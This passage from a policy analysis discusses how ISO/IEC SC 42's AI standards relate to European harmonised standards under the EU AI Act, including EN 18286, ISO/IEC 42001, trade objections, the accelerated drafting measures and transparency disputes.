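Her empirical analysis was preliminary and covered more than SC 42, but the committee's resolutions fit her theory reasonably well. Twenty-five of the 34 resolutions of October 2024 passed without objection, and the disputes did not divide the members into American and Chinese camps. The theory may fit less well as SC 42 takes on more work on ethics and society. Members also split over the proposed template for documenting ethical implications, though the objections came from Germany and the United Kingdom, not the United States or China.

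Another worry is that large companies, rather than states, have too much power in standards committees. They can pay for experts year after year, while small companies and consumer groups seldom can. Corporate influence could matter as much as national rivalry, but it is harder to measure because SC 42's lists of officers and editors show their countries, not their employers. For example, a count by country would split Huawei's presence between China and the United States. Huawei briefs Chinese officials on the committee's progress, but the lists put Diab, who worked for Huawei when SC 42 began its work, under the United States.

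## SC 42 and the European standards for the EU AI Act

Influence in SC 42 would matter more if European law gave the committee's standards legal force. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It describes these duties in broad terms and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which come from Europe's own standards organisations. An SC 42 standard can become a harmonised standard only if these organisations adopt it and the European Commission accepts the result.

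### From a request to a legal effect

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, to write standards for the future Act. In June 2025 it replaced this request, M/593, with an amended one, M/613, to match the final law. The work covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is drafting the standards.

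After CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and the request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The first AI standard to reach this stage was EN 18286, on quality management. The dates below come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation; CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025); and a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

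| Step | Who is responsible | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023, replaced June 2025 |
| Draft for comment | JTC 21 | October 2025 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | Commission | 14 October 2026 |

Citation creates the presumption of conformity. For example, the Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and serious incidents. If the company follows EN 18286, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still try to prove otherwise, but according to the European Commission, the burden of proof is then on them. The company may instead demonstrate compliance without using the standard.

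An SC 42 standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act. SC 42 is not part of a European standards organisation, and the Commission does not send it requests. Its documents also lack the annex that matches each clause of a harmonised standard to the articles of the Act. A company could show an authority its certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard on AI management systems, but the authority would not have to presume that the company complies with the Act.

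Harmonised standards can also spare a manufacturer an outside inspection, because some EU product laws let manufacturers that apply them assess their own products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act, allows this for a high-risk product only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards covering all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The manufacturer can also meet this condition with "common specifications", which are fallback rules adopted by the Commission. Applying EN 18286 is not enough, because it covers the duty to have a quality management system, which is in a different part of the Act.

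The Commission has no vote in JTC 21 or SC 42, but it has a lot of influence in JTC 21, whose members know that it can refuse to cite their work. No government has a comparable power over SC 42. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers in JTC 21 by the time the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. They attend meetings and advise on the law but do not draft the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, conclude that the EU has robust ways to intervene in standard-setting, but that using them may damage the legitimacy of the European system.

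### How SC 42's work reaches JTC 21

Many national bodies belong to both SC 42 and JTC 21, and their experts can work in both. The United States and China have no vote in JTC 21, but their companies can take part through European subsidiaries because experts apply through the national bodies.

The United Kingdom has had as many project editors in SC 42 as any other country, and its national body, BSI, remains a member of CEN. But under a 2022 amendment to EU law, only national bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area can make the main decisions on standards requested by the Commission. British experts can therefore help write a harmonised standard, but BSI has no say in whether it is adopted.

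SC 42 also has formal links with JTC 21. It has had a representative to JTC 21 since 2021 and formed a group on joint projects in 2022. The Vienna Agreement, which ISO and CEN concluded in 1991, allows them to develop a standard together, with one organisation leading the drafting and both holding votes on the text in parallel. It also allows CEN to adopt a finished ISO standard. CENELEC has a similar agreement with IEC.

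JTC 21 has three main options when SC 42 has already covered a subject:

- **Adopt the text unchanged.** The international standard becomes a European one, and CEN's members must publish it nationally and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. SC 42's experts have then decided all the wording.
- **Adopt it with changes.** JTC 21 might replace a definition or add a requirement, so SC 42's text remains the starting point.
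- **Write a European standard.** JTC 21 controls the structure and wording, though it can still borrow passages or refer to SC 42's documents.

European adoption of an international standard does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on AI risk management, but JTC 21 has a separate standard on the subject. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from JTC 21's secretariat for a Council working party, lists that standard among the responses to the Commission's request. An SC 42 text can therefore be official European guidance without giving companies that follow it the presumption of conformity.

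### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not become the European standard

The Commission says European work should preferably rely on international standards, but it made an exception for quality management. In its view, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the system that the AI Act requires. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act.

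ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation sets its own objectives for AI, assesses the risks and decides how to treat them. It compares its measures with a list of controls in an annex and may leave out controls it considers unnecessary, provided it explains why. An auditor checks whether the organisation has a working system for managing AI, so two certified companies may accept very different levels of risk.

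EN 18286 has a narrower purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems, and the standard's full title includes the words "EU AI Act regulatory purposes". A provider's procedures must ensure that its products comply with the law, whatever its own objectives. They cover the whole life of a system, including monitoring after sale and reports to the authorities.

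The two approaches also define risk differently. ISO's general standard on risk management, on which ISO/IEC 23894 builds, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's, and the effect can be positive. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. In 2024, the Commission's Joint Research Centre cited this difference as a reason why existing international standards might not be adequate for the Act.

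If the company's software for ranking applicants wrongly rejects a few older candidates, the company may suffer very little, because its customers are employers and most rejected candidates never find out why. Judged by the company's objectives, the risk could look small. But the rejections may be unlawful discrimination, and the Act requires the company to deal with that risk even if doing so is bad for business.

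The Commission's criticism is fair but easy to exaggerate. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems may affect individuals and society, so a careful company would probably notice the problem with older candidates. The company then has considerable freedom in deciding what to do about it. That freedom is reasonable in a standard for organisations worldwide, which operate under different laws, but it gives a European regulator little to rely on.

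EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are likely to overlap in practice. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 defined terms from both management-system standards and the AI Act. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should be able to reuse much of its work on document control, staff training and internal audits, but would have to add the legal parts.

### The objection about costs and trade

Industry groups and American organisations reply that separate European standards raise costs and create trade barriers. A company that sells in many countries would prefer to set up one system and pay for one audit. If Europe has its own standard, the company has to compare two texts, fill the gaps and perhaps pay for a second assessment. Large companies can spread this expense over many sales, so it probably matters more to small exporters. The argument is strongest where the two standards set much the same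 requirements in different words.

Turning this into a case under WTO law is harder, because the duty to use international standards does not apply where they would be ineffective or inappropriate. A code of practice attached to the WTO agreement places a similar duty on standards organisations, with the same exception.

Europe can make good use of this exception to defend EN 18286. The agreement's list of legitimate aims includes health and safety but not fundamental rights, though the list gives only examples. In a 2002 dispute over which fish could be sold in Europe as sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would be effective and appropriate. A country challenging EN 18286 would therefore have to show that ISO/IEC 42001 could achieve the AI Act's aims, despite the freedom that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to companies.

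Europe's defence against the complaint about unnecessary costs would be weaker for some other subjects. For example, a standard method for measuring an image classifier's error rate can serve European, American and Chinese regulators equally well. If JTC 21 wrote its own version without a reason connected to safety or rights, the complaint would be fairly convincing.

### A Chinese-led standard as a test case

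A Chinese standards official has said that EU bodies adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a Chinese-led standard on managing data quality, as a reference for assessing compliance. If this meant compliance with the AI Act, the adoption would be an impressive example of Chinese influence on European regulation.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, counts only one published harmonised standard for the Act, which covers quality management. ISO/IEC 5259-4 therefore does not give anyone a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission asked for a standard on the governance and quality of datasets, and JTC 21 has been developing European standards on datasets and bias to meet the request.

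The official may have meant only that CEN and CENELEC can adopt an SC 42 standard as a European one, as they did with ISO/IEC 23894, or that JTC 21 can refer to one in a draft. Either would be a success for the Chinese experts because it would bring their work to the attention of European companies. A company could also follow ISO/IEC 5259-4 voluntarily and use the resulting records as evidence of good data management. It would still have to show that its data meet the Act's requirements, for instance that they represent the people on whom the system will be used.

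Chinese-led wording could later gain legal effect if JTC 21 includes it in a harmonised standard. But European national bodies would first have to approve the text and the Commission would have to cite it, so China could not give the wording legal effect through SC 42 alone.

### Late drafts and a shortcut

CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards. The Parliament's researchers give the next deadline as August 2025, while JTC 21's secretariat gave August 2026. The later date is more plausible, because the Commission issued the amended request only in June 2025. The two organisations met the new deadline only for EN 18286.

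The secretariat blamed the technical difficulty of the work, the time it takes to reach consensus and the many new experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission's timetable was also ambitious. It made its first request more than a year before the Act became law, so JTC 21 began writing standards for a text that was still changing.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and deal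 with the comments in the next version of the standard.

The last measure weakens national bodies a good deal. Under ISO's rules, a draft that needs technical changes after the enquiry normally goes to another vote. Under the October measures, a country that supports a draft but finds a mistake in it may have to wait until the next edition for a correction. Its only strong means of getting one sooner is to vote against the whole draft.

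The measures were controversial. Hennessy and Mügge cite an article from the news service MLex whose headline called them a "pause of consensus process" with "international fallout". The main objection is that, in standards that affect fundamental rights, a few experts can settle difficult questions before the others see the text. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and other public interests, that the enquiry remained open to everyone and that the measures were temporary. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC was later positive about its part in EN 18286. But this is weak evidence about the shortcut, because EN 18286 was about to go to enquiry when the boards met and was probably not one of the six delayed drafts.

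The objection would be less serious if the public knew who wrote the standards. JTC 21's secretariat says that participants come from more than 20 countries and include large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs, but it does not specify in its slides how many belong to each group. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. It argued that the public should know the experts' employers and the consultants' clients, because the EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law.

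The Commission answered that standardisation is a private activity and that it holds no documents showing the experts' affiliations, so it could not refute the complaint about dominance from its own records. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

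### What companies can rely on now

EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act in late October 2026, and the others were still under development. Some announcements did not clearly distinguish publication from citation. In July, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity", but companies using the standard had no such presumption until the Commission cited it almost three months later.

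Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists late standards and slow work on national authorities among its reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

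The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. Providers would then have to work out their own way of complying, unless the Commission adopted common specifications. Some might turn to SC 42's standards for help, which would give the committee influence in Europe without legal recognition.

The Omnibus also gave the European organisations more work, because the Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points companies instead to a voluntary code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity. SC 42's China-led specification on generative AI risks therefore has no European request to contribute to.

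In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the EU's rules on standard-setting that may eventually create another way for SC 42's work to be used in the EU. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the changes would allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under certain conditions, and let other standards organisations contribute. Parliament and the member states may still change the proposal, and it is unclear whether SC 42's documents would qualify.
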